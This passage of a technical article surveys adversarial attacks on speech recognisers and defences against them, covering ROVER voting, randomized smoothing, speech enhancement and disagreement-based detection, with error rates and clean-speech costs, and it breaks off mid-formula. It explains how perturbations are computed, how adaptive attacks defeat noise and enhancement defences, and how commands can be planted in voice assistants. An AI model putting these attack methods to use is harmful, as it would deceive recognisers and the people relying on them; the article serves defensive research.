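# ROVER voting and speech enhancement as defences in speech recognition, and what they cost on ordinary speech

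## Adversarial recordings and how a defence is measured

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into text. Voice assistants, dictation software, captioning services and some car controls depend on it. Most current systems are neural networks trained on large collections of transcribed speech, and they share a weakness with networks that classify images. Someone who knows the network can calculate a faint noise and add it to a recording so that the transcript changes completely, while a human listener still hears the original sentence. A recording altered in this way is called an adversarial recording.

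Speech researchers had developed two tools for other purposes that also looked useful against such recordings. Speech enhancement removes noise from a recording while keeping the speech. ROVER (Recognizer Output Voting Error Reduction), which the US standards institute NIST introduced in 1997, merges several transcripts of one recording by voting word by word. Olivier and Raj (2021) built a defence from both in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*. A claim that such a defence works means little unless we know which attack it was tested against, how loud the added noise was, and how many errors the defence causes on unaltered speech.

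### From audio to text

A recogniser receives a waveform, a list of numbers, typically 16,000 per second of sound. DeepSpeech, the target of much early work on attacks, cuts the waveform into 50 frames per second and describes each frame by its frequencies. A neural network then gives every frame a probability for each letter, for the space, and for a "blank" symbol that stands for no character. A decoder picks a likely string of symbols, merges repeats, and then deletes the blanks. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives the example of a, a, b, blank, blank, b, which becomes "abb" because the blanks keep the two b's from merging. This scheme is called connectionist temporal classification, or CTC.

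Newer recognisers such as OpenAI's Whisper have an encoder-decoder design. The encoder condenses the recording, and the decoder generates the text piece by piece, based on the audio and the text so far. In both designs, calculus gives a gradient, which shows for every sample of the waveform whether raising it slightly would make a given transcript more or less probable. An attack keeps the network fixed and uses this gradient to adjust the audio, much as training uses gradients to adjust the network.

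The usual score for a transcript is the word error rate (WER). A program aligns the transcript with a correct reference text, counts the substituted words S, the deleted words D and the inserted words I, and divides by the number of words N in the reference:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose a speaker says "please turn off the kitchen light" and the recogniser outputs "please turn on the light". The recogniser has replaced "off" with "on" and left out "kitchen", so the WER is (1 + 1 + 0)/6, or 33%. WER doesn't depend on how much an error changes the meaning, so replacing "off" with "on", which reverses the command, raises the WER as much as replacing "the" with "a".

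WER can exceed 100% because it counts inserted words. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) reports 485.7% for one recogniser under heavy attack, whereas Olivier and Raj cap the value at 100%. Even when WER is low, many sentences can contain errors. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026), Whisper had a WER of only 2.03% on the clean test recordings of LibriSpeech, a standard corpus of read English, but 24.08% of the sentences contained at least one error.

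### What the attacker wants and knows

An attacker adds a signal δ, called the adversarial perturbation, to the original waveform x, so the recogniser receives x + δ. An untargeted attack only has to ruin the transcript, which amounts to a denial of service. A targeted attack, which is harder, has to produce a sentence the attacker chose, such as a command to a voice assistant. Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that targeted attacks were feasible. They picked ten wrong sentences for each of 100 recordings and made DeepSpeech output every one without a misspelling.

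They assumed a white-box attacker, who has complete knowledge of the network and its parameters. This assumption deliberately favours the attacker. Olivier and Raj make it too, reasoning that white-box attacks are the hardest to defend against, so a defence that works against them should also work against attackers who know less.

An attacker without access to a recogniser can compute the perturbation on a different one, but whether it transfers seems to depend heavily on how closely related the two recognisers are. Żelasko and colleagues exchanged perturbations between DeepSpeech 2 and an encoder-decoder Transformer. At one low noise level, perturbations raised DeepSpeech 2's WER from 10.9% to 46.4% when computed on DeepSpeech 2 itself, but only to 13.7% when computed on the Transformer. Targeted sentences did not transfer at all. These attacks were fairly weak, so the experiment does not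 rule out transfer by stronger ones.

The results are very different when the models are closely related. Companies often train a public model further on their own recordings (fine-tuning) and keep the result private. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on the public model without querying the private one. Across Polish, Portuguese and Arabic and four public models, the perturbations raised the fine-tuned recognisers' average WER from 16.4% to 92.6%. Keeping a fine-tuned model's parameters secret therefore gives little protection if the public model it was trained from can be downloaded.

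### Two attacks and two yardsticks

Most of the experiments on voting and enhancement use one of two attacks, or a close variant. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in its usual untargeted form, maximises error within a fixed noise limit:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y)$$

Here f is the recogniser, y is the true transcript, and L is the loss, which is small when f gives y a high probability. The condition under the "max" caps the size of each sample of the perturbation at ε.

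The Carlini and Wagner attack (CW) has a chosen sentence, written y with a subscript T, and no fixed limit. In the form that Olivier and Raj use, it minimises

$$L(f(x+\delta),\, y_T) + \lambda\,\|\delta\|_2$$

The first term falls as the attacker's sentence becomes more probable. The second term penalises the perturbation's loudness, with weight λ. The attacker adjusts λ repeatedly to find the quietest perturbation that still produces the sentence.

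Both attacks need a measure of "quiet". The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the overall strength of the speech with that of the perturbation, on the logarithmic decibel scale:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

If the speech has on average twenty times the amplitude of the perturbation, the SNR is 20 × log₁₀ 20, or about 26 dB. Doubling the perturbation's amplitude lowers the SNR by 6 dB, so a lower SNR means a louder attack. Olivier and Raj suggest that a person would typically struggle to hear a perturbation when the SNR is above 20 to 25 dB.

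That threshold is rough, because audibility also depends on which frequencies the noise occupies. A later variant of CW, the Imperceptible attack, puts the perturbation at frequencies where the speech masks it. According to Olivier and Raj, this makes it harder to hear but doesn't improve its SNR. Papers also calculate decibel values differently. Carlini and Wagner's average of −31 dB compares the loudest sample of the perturbation with the loudest sample of the recording, while Pizarro and colleagues average the ratio over short stretches of audio. Neither measure is directly comparable with a value from the formula above.

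The two attacks need different measures. PGD has a fixed noise budget, so the useful measure is how much it raises the WER within that budget. On undefended DeepSpeech 2, Olivier and Raj measured a WER of 8% without an attack, 63% under PGD at 35 dB and 100% at 25 dB. A good defence lowers the WER under attack at the same SNR.

CW has no limit on how much noise it can add, so it should always succeed eventually. Its success rate is therefore almost useless for judging a defence, and the amount of noise it needed is more informative. Olivier and Raj found that CW succeeded at an SNR of 27 dB against the undefended recogniser and 16 dB when the audio was first compressed to MP3, with a WER of 100% against the true sentence in both cases. The attacker had to make the perturbation about three and a half times larger in amplitude to get past the compression, and at 16 dB a listener has a fair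 chance of noticing it.

### Attackers who know about the defence

It is easy to build a defence that stops an older attack. *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019), which proposes a more robust attack, remarks that most CW perturbations stop working when someone adds imperceptible random noise.

A defender who adds noise and replays old CW recordings will see excellent results, but *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* gives good reason to distrust them. The attacker computed those perturbations for a recogniser without noise, and an attacker who expects noise will compute different ones.

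An adaptive attack takes the defence into account when computing the adversarial input. The standard warning against testing without one is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which examined nine image-recognition defences presented at one leading conference as able to withstand white-box attackers. Seven worked mainly by disrupting the attacker's gradients, and adaptive attacks broke six of those completely and the other partially. Adversarial inputs for these seven had existed all along, but the original tests had not found them.

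Noise and enhancement can both spoil gradients in this way, and attackers have a standard remedy for each. If the defence adds new random noise on every pass, the gradient from one pass partly reflects noise that will not recur. Expectation over transformation averages the gradients from many draws of the noise, so the effects of individual draws cancel and the direction they share remains. The attacker needs to know only the distribution of the noise. Olivier and Raj average 16 gradients at each step.

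An enhancement filter poses another problem for the attacker, who may be unable to differentiate it. Because such a filter's output is close to its input, the attacker can use the straight-through estimator. This method runs the audio through the real filter but computes the gradient as if the filter were the identity function, so that any small change to the input would come out unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but Athalye and colleagues found such approximations good enough in practice.

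Olivier and Raj ran PGD at 35 dB against one version of their own defence, and gradient averaging raised the WER from 29% to 34%. They take this as evidence that their defence does more than hide gradients. That is plausible, but the comparison tests only averaging, and an attacker who used more than 16 gradients per step might have raised the WER further.

Pizarro and colleagues' defence randomly switches the numerical precision in which the recogniser calculates. With this defence on one German recogniser, ordinary CW recordings failed to produce the exact target sentence about 43% of the time. When the attack optimised for all the precisions together, it produced the target sentence every time, with a perturbation only about one decibel louder.

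### Voting under random noise

Randomised smoothing, the idea behind the 2021 defence, also comes from image classification. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise to an image many times, classify each noisy copy, and output the most frequent label. Because the noise is much larger than the perturbation, noisy copies of the original and attacked images are statistically nearly the same, so the vote usually gives the same label. For classifiers, there is also a mathematical guarantee. In their ImageNet experiments, raising the standard deviation of the noise, sigma, from 0.25 to 1.00 extended the protection to larger perturbations but cut accuracy on ordinary images from 67% to 44%.

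The noise is easy to apply to speech, but the vote is not. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so a hundred noisy passes will mostly return the same few. A recogniser can output any sentence, and the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with length. Olivier and Raj report that 100 noisy passes over one recording typically gave 100 different transcripts, and so no majority, even with their most stable models and with noise 15 dB below the speech.

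Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose, unrealistically, that a recogniser has an 80% chance of getting each word of a twenty-word sentence right, independently of the others. Only about one in a hundred transcripts will then be entirely correct (0.8²⁰ ≈ 1%), and nothing identifies which one it is. But at any given position, about eighty of the hundred will have the correct word.

Voting on whole sentences did not help DeepSpeech 2. With moderate noise, its WER was 27% both from a single noisy pass and after a majority vote over 100 whole-sentence transcripts. With twice the sigma, the vote raised WER from 63% to 69%. The correct words are spread across the transcripts, so a vote has to work on individual words to recover them, as ROVER does.

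### What counts as success

A defence can succeed in three ways, which papers do not always distinguish. It may recover what the speaker said. It may only block the attacker's sentence, so that the transcript is still wrong but in some other way. Or it may flag the recording as suspect without producing a transcript.

Żelasko and colleagues score each attacked transcript twice, against the true sentence to measure recovery and against the attacker's sentence to measure blocking. Under the Imperceptible attack, undefended DeepSpeech 2 had a WER of 5.1% against the attacker's sentence, so the attack had nearly complete control. Adding random noise raised that figure to 80.1%, but the WER against the true sentence was still 98.8%. A vocoder, which regenerates the speech from a compressed description, blocked the attacker's sentence entirely and lowered the WER against the true sentence to 48.0%.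 That may be enough to stop a voice assistant from obeying a planted command, but it is too inaccurate for captions.

Pizarro and colleagues also used their changes of precision to detect attacks, on the theory that an attacked recording gives less consistent transcripts than an ordinary one. For the same German recogniser, the detector scored 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance, but it scored 0.48 against the adaptive attack.

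Voting and enhancement normally aim to recover the true sentence, and two quantities measure how well they do it. The first is the harm under attack, measured as the WER against the true sentence when the noise is limited, or as the SNR the attacker needs when it is not. The second is clean WER, the error rate on unattacked speech with the defence switched on. Most recordings in most applications are ordinary speech, so clean WER affects users even if nobody attacks the system.

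*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports WER for Whisper-small on both clean and attacked speech. Without a defence, the WER on clean LibriSpeech was 4.75%, and one attack raised it to 99.52%. With each of eight defences, the clean WER was between 4.80% and 6.76%, so the defences added between 0.05 and about 2 errors per hundred words. Several of them brought the WER under that attack down to near the clean baseline. A different attack, which the paper introduces, kept the WER high across the defended models, so a WER measured under one attack applies only to that attack.

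Clean WER is the steadier of the two numbers, but small differences in it also call for some caution. Olivier and Raj, like Żelasko and colleagues, attacked only the first 100 recordings of the LibriSpeech test set because attacks take so long to compute. Undefended DeepSpeech 2 had a clean WER of 8% on those 100 recordings in Olivier and Raj's experiments, and 9.7% on the full set.

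## How ROVER merges several transcripts into one

ROVER came out of benchmark testing, long before anyone computed adversarial recordings. In the 1990s NIST ran evaluations in which companies and universities transcribed the same speech, so it had several transcripts of every recording. *A Post-Processing System to Yield Reduced Word Error Rates* (Fiscus, 1997) introduced ROVER, a program that merges such transcripts into one, ideally with fewer errors than the best of them.

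The idea was based on a comparison of the two best systems in NIST's 1997 evaluation, which used English telephone conversations. BBN's system had a WER of 44.9% and Carnegie Mellon's 45.1%, a difference too small to be statistically significant. But the two systems often made errors in different places. Of 5,919 segments containing an error, 738 had errors only in BBN's transcript and 755 only in Carnegie Mellon's. So in about a quarter of these segments, one of the two transcripts was correct. Two transcripts aren't enough to tell which one is correct, but with more, the most common word at each point is a reasonable guess.

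Fiscus merged the transcripts of five systems from that evaluation, whose individual WERs ran from 44.9% to 50.2%. A plain count of votes gave 39.7%, and the best of his three voting schemes gave 39.4%. Voting made about 12% fewer errors than the best single system, and the plain count beat each of the five systems on all four significance tests NIST used. These error rates are far higher than Whisper's 2% on LibriSpeech because telephone conversations are much harder to transcribe than audiobooks, and recognisers were far weaker then.

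### Building the word transition network

ROVER votes word by word, so it first aligns the transcripts to match up corresponding words. If one transcript has an extra word near the beginning, its fifth word corresponds to the fourth word of the others, and comparing words by position would mismatch the rest of the sentence. ROVER stores the alignment in a word transition network, which can be pictured as a table with one row per transcript and one column, or slot, for each point where at least one transcript has a word.

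For two transcripts, ROVER uses the same kind of alignment as NIST's software for computing WER. Dynamic programming finds the cheapest way of turning one transcript into the other. It fills a grid in which D(i, j) is the lowest cost of aligning the first i words of one transcript with the first j words of the other:

$$D(i,j)=\min\begin{cases} D(i-1,\,j-1)+c_{\text{pair}}\\ D(i-1,\,j)+c_{\text{del}}\\ D(i,\,j-1)+c_{\text{ins}}\end{cases}$$

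The top line pairs the two words, adding no penalty if they are identical and a substitution penalty if they differ. Each of the other two lines leaves one of the words unpaired. Tracing the path with the lowest total penalty back from the last cell of the grid gives the alignment.

In principle a grid with five dimensions would align five transcripts in the same way, but for transcripts of twenty words it would already have 21⁵, or about four million, cells. Fiscus settled for an approximation that merges the transcripts one at a time. The first transcript becomes the base network, with a single word in each slot. ROVER aligns the second transcript to it and updates the network as follows:

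- If the two words match, the slot receives a second copy of the word.
- If they differ, the slot receives the new word as a competitor.
- If the new transcript has nothing at this point, the slot receives a "no word" entry.
- If the new transcript has an extra word, ROVER opens a new slot, which holds that word and one "no word" entry for each transcript already in the network.

ROVER then aligns the third transcript to the enlarged network, and repeats this with each remaining transcript. A later transcript can match any word already in a slot, and it can skip a slot that contains a "no word" entry without penalty. In the final vote, "no word" is a candidate like any other. If it wins, ROVER outputs nothing for that slot. This removes words that only a minority of recognisers inserted.

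Suppose a speaker says "turn the kitchen light off" and three recognisers each make one mistake. Recogniser A hears "chicken" for "kitchen", B writes "of" for "off", and C drops "the". Merging them in that order gives this network:

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | turn | the | chicken | light | off |
| B | turn | the | kitchen | light | of |
| C | turn | (no word) | kitchen | light | off |
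| Most votes | turn | the | kitchen | light | off |

Each of the three transcripts has a WER of 20%, but the merged transcript has no errors. None of the recognisers produced the correct sentence, so a vote on whole sentences could not have chosen it.

### Why the order matters

The result can change if ROVER merges the same transcripts in a different order. Suppose it merges C directly after A, before B has put "kitchen" into the third slot. C has four words and A has five, and two alignments tie, each with one substitution and one missing word. One leaves "the" without a partner and matches "kitchen" with "chicken", as in the table. The other matches "kitchen" with "the" and leaves "chicken" without a partner. The first is better, but ROVER has no basis in the text for choosing it.

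If the program picks the second alignment, B no longer fits the network well. The result then depends on how the program weighs insertions against substitutions. Either the two votes for "the" end up in different slots and the output loses the word, or the third slot ends in a tie between "chicken", "kitchen" and "no word". Merging A and B first avoids this ambiguity, because "kitchen" is already in the network when C is added.

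Fiscus acknowledged that merging transcripts in sequence does not guarantee the best network, and he did not try to optimise the order. A common precaution is to start with the most accurate recogniser's transcript. López and Luque (2026), in *TID System for Speech-COSER Challenge 2026*, align every other transcript to the one from their best system, which also breaks ties.

Alignment is more likely to go wrong on longer recordings. In *MOVER*, Kamo, Ochiai and colleagues (2025) wanted to merge transcripts of whole meetings, where each system separately estimates who spoke when. They scored the results with a variant of WER that also penalises words assigned to the wrong speaker or to a time too far from the correct one. On one set of meetings, the best single system scored 10.81%. Simply matching up the speaker labels and running NIST's ROVER program gave a worse score of 11.32%.

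MOVER, an extension of ROVER, lets two words match or compete only if the systems place them at overlapping times, with five seconds of tolerance. It also corrects the timing where the order of the merged words conflicts with their time stamps. With both changes, the error rate fell from 11.32% to 9.89%. The voting rule was still a plain count, so the improvement came from better alignment and timing.

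### Counting votes and weighing confidence

Many recognisers attach a confidence score between 0 and 1 to every word. Fiscus combined these scores with the vote count. For word w in slot i, the score is

$$\mathrm{Score}(w,i)=\alpha\,\frac{N(w,i)}{N_s}+(1-\alpha)\,C(w,i)$$

N(w, i) is the number of transcripts with word w in slot i, N_s is the total number of transcripts, and C(w, i) is the confidence in that word. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms. ROVER picks the highest-scoring word in each slot without using the neighbouring words, although Fiscus thought that context might help significantly.

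Fiscus's three voting schemes differ in how they use confidence. The first sets α to 1, so only the vote count matters. The second uses the average confidence of the recognisers that proposed the word, and the third uses the highest. Recognisers give no confidence score where they output no word, so the second and third schemes need a fixed value for "no word". He chose this value and α by trying a grid of combinations on training data and keeping the one with the lowest WER.

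For average confidence, the search gave an α of 0.2 and a "no word" confidence of 0.8. With those settings a single recogniser can overrule two others. If A's confidence in "chicken" is 0.9, while B and C have an average confidence of 0.55 in "kitchen", the scores are:

$$\text{chicken: } 0.2\times\tfrac13+0.8\times0.9\approx0.79 \qquad \text{kitchen: } 0.2\times\tfrac23+0.8\times0.55\approx0.57$$

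The value set for "no word" matters just as much. In the second slot, "no word" has one vote and scores about 0.71, so "the" wins only if its two votes have an average confidence above roughly 0.72. A lower value for "no word" would keep more words like this one, but also more spurious insertions.

Confidence scores helped a lot when few systems voted. On development data with three systems, whose WERs ranged from 44.5% to 52.0%, the plain count gave a WER of 43.5%, while average and maximum confidence gave 40.7% and 40.4%. Ties were the main problem with the plain count, which produced 5,320 of them in roughly 30,000 words. The program broke these ties arbitrarily, whereas the confidence schemes left none to break that way.

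With the five systems of 1997, the advantage of using confidence scores over counting votes shrank to 0.2 or 0.3 points. Fiscus suspected that his settings, tuned on systems from 1996, did not suit the new ones. Votes among five systems probably also tie less often than votes among three, so the confidence scores would affect fewer results.

The NIST program simply counts votes by default, according to its manual page, *rover* (2001). An option sets the confidence of "no word" to its share of the votes in the slot, so the user doesn't have to tune that number. López and Luque recommend an odd number of voters to reduce ties, but ties can still occur when, for example, three recognisers output three different words.

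### Why voting removes errors

Take three recognisers that each get 10% of the slots wrong, independently of one another. Assume the worst about their mistakes, namely that any two that are wrong in the same slot propose the same wrong word. The vote then fails whenever at least two of the three are wrong:

$$3\times0.1^2\times0.9+0.1^3=0.027+0.001=0.028$$

The merged transcript has 2.8% of its slots wrong, although each recogniser had 10%. Five such recognisers would bring the figure down to 0.9%.

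These numbers hold only if the recognisers err independently. Suppose all three make the same mistake on 6% of the slots, perhaps because of an unusual surname or a slammed door, and their other errors are independent. Each recogniser still errs on 10% of the slots, but the vote now errs on about 6.5%. If they share all their errors, the vote errs on 10%, the same as a single recogniser.

The 1997 results show signs of both effects. The five systems had an average WER of 47.6%, and at that level a strict majority is hardly more accurate than a single system. If their errors had been independent, and the systems that got a word wrong had always chosen the same wrong word, the vote would have got about 45% of the slots wrong. The plain count achieved 39.7%, probably because systems that get a word wrong often choose different wrong words, so two correct votes out of five can win. But if the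 errors had been independent and no two systems had ever made the same mistake, the vote would have got fewer than 16% of the slots wrong.

This calculation is rough because WER also counts inserted words, but the actual result is far enough above 16% to suggest that the five systems shared many errors. The comparison of BBN and Carnegie Mellon also suggests this. In the remaining 4,426 of the 5,919 faulty segments, both transcripts contained an error, though not necessarily the same one.

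An adversarial perturbation that misleads several recognisers in the same way would produce this kind of shared error. Voting over many noisy passes of one recogniser, as Olivier and Raj do, raises a similar concern because all the passes use the same network. Only experiments can show how far calculations that assume independent voters apply in either case.

### ROVER on ordinary speech today

Developers still use ROVER for its original purpose. The table compares the best single recogniser with the merged transcript in several experiments on unattacked speech. It includes results from Gangbadja, Rouvier and Lefevre (*Beyond Encoder Fusion*, 2026), who voted over the outputs of three recognisers for read English, and from Petrocheilos, Papadopoulou and colleagues (*Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer*, 2026), who develop a commercial service.

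| Experiment | Speech | Voters | Best single (%) | Merged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscus | English telephone conversations | 5 | 44.9 | 39.7 |
| Kamo and colleagues | Meetings | 9 | 10.81 | 9.89 |
| López and Luque | Elderly speakers in rural Spain | 7 | 38.22 | 36.25 |
| Gangbadja and colleagues | LibriSpeech, harder test set | 3 | 9.55 | 7.88 |
| Petrocheilos and colleagues | Greek in noisy surroundings | 2 | 22.89 | 21.94 |

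The differences go in the same direction in every row, but the error measures vary. The meeting score takes speakers and timing into account, and the figures for rural Spain count wrong capitals and punctuation as errors. The last difference is also small, and Petrocheilos and colleagues do not treat gaps of less than about one point as established.

The gains depend heavily on how much the merged systems differ. When Kamo and colleagues merged the four best meeting systems, which were built by the same team, the result was no better than the best of them alone. The 9.89% came from merging nine systems by four teams, and merging only the best system from each team did almost as well. The likely reason is that one team's systems tend to have much in common and so make the same errors.

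Gangbadja and colleagues found something similar when they gave their three recognisers a common decoder. The best recogniser's WER on the harder LibriSpeech test set fell from 9.55% to 8.13%, and voting then lowered it to 7.38%. That was the best final result, but the vote itself removed only about 9% of the errors, compared with 17% when the recognisers were separate.

Because differences between recognisers matter so much, one that is less accurate than the best can still be useful. López and Luque report that adding recognisers up to ten percentage points worse than their best one consistently lowered the WER, though their figures show that the gain can be very small. Adding the weakest recogniser, about ten points behind the best, lowered the merged WER on their internal test by only 0.02 points, whereas adding one about four points behind lowered it by almost a full point.

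A poor recogniser can also make the merged transcript worse. In the Greek-English project, the weakest of the three recognisers on English speech in noisy surroundings had a WER of 138.55%. Merging the other two gave a WER of 16.11%, but adding the third raised it to 19.04%, worse than the 17.72% of the best recogniser alone. On clean Greek, where the same recogniser was the strongest of the three, adding it lowered the merged WER from 6.96% to 3.98%.

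Fiscus already knew of the opposite failure, in which several mediocre systems outvote a good one. This may have happened on one of the four collections of recordings in a second MOVER experiment, where the merged transcript had an error rate of 12.28% and one of the individual systems had 10.87%. Averaged over all four collections, merging still lowered the error rate from 19.62% to 18.54%.

### Silence and overlapping voices

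Petrocheilos and colleagues consider a system ready for customers only if it passes nine tests. Seven of them set a maximum WER for different kinds of Greek and English speech, and one requires the system to identify the language correctly at least 95% of the time. The last requires the system to output no text when the recording contains only silence or noise. Their three recognisers passed seven, six and four tests alone. A vote between the two strongest passed eight.

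ROVER failed the test on silence and noise. On a handful of the 500 clips, the stronger recogniser correctly wrote nothing, but the other invented text that ROVER kept. With two recognisers, an invented word and "no word" get one vote each, so each of these slots is a tie. ROVER breaks ties by average confidence, so invented words presumably won when their confidence was high enough.

The developers then added a rule that suppresses all output whenever the strongest recogniser detects silence, and the combination passed all nine tests. They call this result conditional because they designed the rule after seeing the failure.

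The same property of a two-way vote probably helped when people talked over each other. The strongest recogniser tended to leave out the second speaker, and it dropped close to 40% of the words in overlapping stretches of English meetings. Where it had written nothing, the vote could insert a word that the other recogniser had output with high confidence. Voting lowered the WER on overlapping speech from 53.35% to 37.87%, and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction, based on eighteen meetings, is 11.0 to 19.5 points.

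Setting ROVER to favour a word over silence recovers more speech but also keeps more words that nobody said. With three or more transcripts, an invented word usually has to appear in at least two of them to be kept, unless confidence scores carry a lot of weight.

### Computation and delay

In most of these experiments, voting lowered the clean WER. On ordinary speech, ROVER mainly adds computation and delay, since every recogniser has to process the whole recording. The alignment and the vote add little because they only handle short lists of words.

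*Sommelier* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures how much time voting adds to a pipeline that prepares conversations as training data for speech models. The pipeline runs Whisper, Canary and Parakeet, accepts a word if at least two agree, and otherwise uses Whisper's. On the easier LibriSpeech test set, the average processing time rose from 0.39 seconds with Whisper alone to 1.40 seconds with all three, and it rose by about the same factor on two other test sets. Although the three recognisers ran in parallel, voting had to wait for Canary, the slowest, which caused most of the delay.

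WER fell on all three test sets, from 3.63% to 2.04% on the easier LibriSpeech set, from 6.26% to 3.92% on the harder one, and from 12.19% to 10.66% on recorded talks. The vote also corrected some of Whisper's invented repetitions, such as a string of "Yeah" where the speaker had said "Yeah, big decision for Dan". But the comparison is only with Whisper, not with the other two recognisers on their own, so some of the improvement may come from adding better recognisers.

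The extra time is a minor drawback when preparing training data. The transcription stage took 13.9 seconds for two minutes of audio, still far faster than real time. The extra computation looks harder to justify in the rural Spanish project, which used seven recognisers, one of them with 30 billion parameters, to gain just under two points.

ROVER needs the words from all the voters before it can settle a slot. This wait matters more for live captions and voice assistants, which tolerate less delay. Petrocheilos and colleagues ran their combined system live within their processing-speed limits, but they did not deploy the vote for overlapping speech. They had no detector that could locate overlaps accurately enough in a live stream, and overlaps made up only about 3.2% of their meeting audio. By their estimate, even a perfect detector would have reduced the WER of a whole meeting by less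 than 1% in relative terms. They did not measure how much delay the vote would add to a live transcript.

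## Comparing different recognisers on the same recording

Voting works best when recognisers make different mistakes. That ought to help against adversarial recordings, because an attacker computes a perturbation for one network, and a different network may still hear the original sentence. Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018), in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, give an example. The speaker says "I wish you wouldn't", and the attacker wants "a sight for sore eyes". The perturbation targets version 0.1.0 of Mozilla's DeepSpeech, and three other recognisers transcribe the same file:

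| Recogniser | Transcript |
|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 0.1.0 (attacked) | A sight for sore eyes |
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 | I wish you live |
| Google Cloud Speech and Amazon Transcribe | I wish you wouldn't |

Only the attacked recogniser output the attacker's sentence, but the attack was not designed to fool the other three. An attacker who expects several recognisers can compute one perturbation against all of them. The harder that is, the more protection comparing recognisers provides.

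### Flagging disagreement

Zeng and colleagues' system, MVP-EARS, compares the transcripts instead of voting on them, and flags the recording as adversarial if they differ too much. They took the idea from multiversion programming, in which independent teams write versions of the same program and the versions are checked against each other as they run. Flight control software on modern airliners works this way because a flaw in one version is unlikely to appear in the others.

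MVP-EARS protects a target recogniser by running one or more auxiliary recognisers on the same recording. It converts each transcript into a phonetic code, so that words that sound alike count as the same. It then scores the similarity between the target's transcript and each auxiliary transcript from 0 to 1, using the Jaro-Winkler measure, which depends on how many characters two texts share in roughly the same positions. A classifier trained on ordinary and adversarial recordings uses these scores to flag recordings as adversarial.

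The data consisted of 2,400 ordinary recordings from LibriSpeech and 2,400 adversarial ones, all of which fooled DeepSpeech 0.1.0. CW produced 1,800 of the adversarial recordings. The other 600 came from an attack that does not need the network's parameters but could plant only two words in each recording. Zeng and colleagues obtained these error rates:

| Auxiliary recognisers | False alarms (%) | Missed attacks (%) |
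|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Google Cloud Speech | 1.71 | 0.46 |
| Amazon Transcribe | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| All three | 0.04 | 0.21 |

With all three auxiliaries, the classifier was right 99.88% of the time. It also detected attacks of a type absent from its training data. After training on CW recordings, it detected 99.33% of the two-word attacks, and after training on the two-word attacks, it detected every CW recording. However, the false-alarm rate of 0.04% comes from a single false alarm in 2,400 recordings, so the real rate could easily be several times higher.

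Detection does not change clean WER, because it leaves the target's transcript of an accepted recording unchanged. But it does affect ordinary users through false alarms, which are probably rarer on LibriSpeech than on other speech, because its audiobook readings are easy to transcribe and good recognisers mostly agree on them. Zeng and colleagues' detector fell below 80% accuracy when the auxiliary recogniser was Kaldi, an open-source system that did poorly on their ordinary recordings.

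Zeng and colleagues also added noise about twice as strong as the speech to 118 ordinary recordings, and the detector flagged more than 90% of them. They count this as success against untargeted attacks, but nobody had optimised the noise to fool a recogniser, and a microphone in a very loud room could record something similar. The result could equally be described as a false-alarm rate of over 90% in heavy noise. This may not matter much in practice, since the WER on these recordings was above 80% and the transcripts were of little use.

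### What a flag needs and what a vote needs

Detecting an attack is easier than recovering the correct sentence, because a detector needs only one recogniser that disagrees with the target, even if that recogniser's transcript is also wrong. Voting recovers the sentence only if the correct word gets more votes than any other in every slot.

The first two transcripts in the example have no word in common, which is enough to raise an alarm. ROVER could not choose between them, because every word position would be tied. Adding Google's transcript would give "I", "wish" and "you" two votes each, but leave a three-way tie between "eyes", "live" and "wouldn't" for the last word. Adding Amazon's transcript as well would break that tie by giving "wouldn't" two of the four votes.

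The difference between voting and detection grows as the attacker fools more recognisers. If two of four output the attacker's sentence and the other two output the true one, the vote is tied. If three output the attacker's sentence, it wins the vote, but a detector could still register the fourth's disagreement.

A recording flagged as an attack still has no usable transcript. A voice assistant can ask the speaker to repeat the command, but an untargeted attack is meant to prevent transcription, so it succeeds even when it is detected. Defending against it requires a method that recovers the words.

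Detection can also miss small changes. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that MVP-EARS will probably fail if the attacker's sentence resembles the original. Suppose a speaker says "turn on the light" and the attacker makes the target write "turn off the light". Compared letter by letter, these sentences have a Jaro-Winkler score of about 0.97. In one experiment with a simple threshold, MVP-EARS raised an alarm only if the score fell below a value between 0.82 and 0.88, depending on the auxiliary recogniser. The pronunciation codes would change the score somewhat, but MVP-EARS would probably still miss this attack, even though it fooled only one recogniser. A vote would do better here, because if three other recognisers transcribed "on", ROVER would output "on".

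### Attacking several recognisers at once

Zeng and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to fool several different recognisers with one recording, and their experiments supported this. They tried a method proposed with CommanderSong, an attack on Kaldi, for fooling DeepSpeech too. The method uses a recording that already fools Kaldi as the starting point for a CW attack on DeepSpeech. The resulting recordings fooled DeepSpeech but no longer fooled Kaldi. Chaining an attack on DeepSpeech 0.1.0 with one on DeepSpeech 0.1.1 also failed. Even changing a single Kaldi setting made CommanderSong's recordings fail.

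These failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because in a chain the second attack takes no account of the first recogniser and is free to undo the first attack. A joint attack puts all the recognisers into one objective:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| + c\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L(f_k(x+\delta),\,y_T)$$

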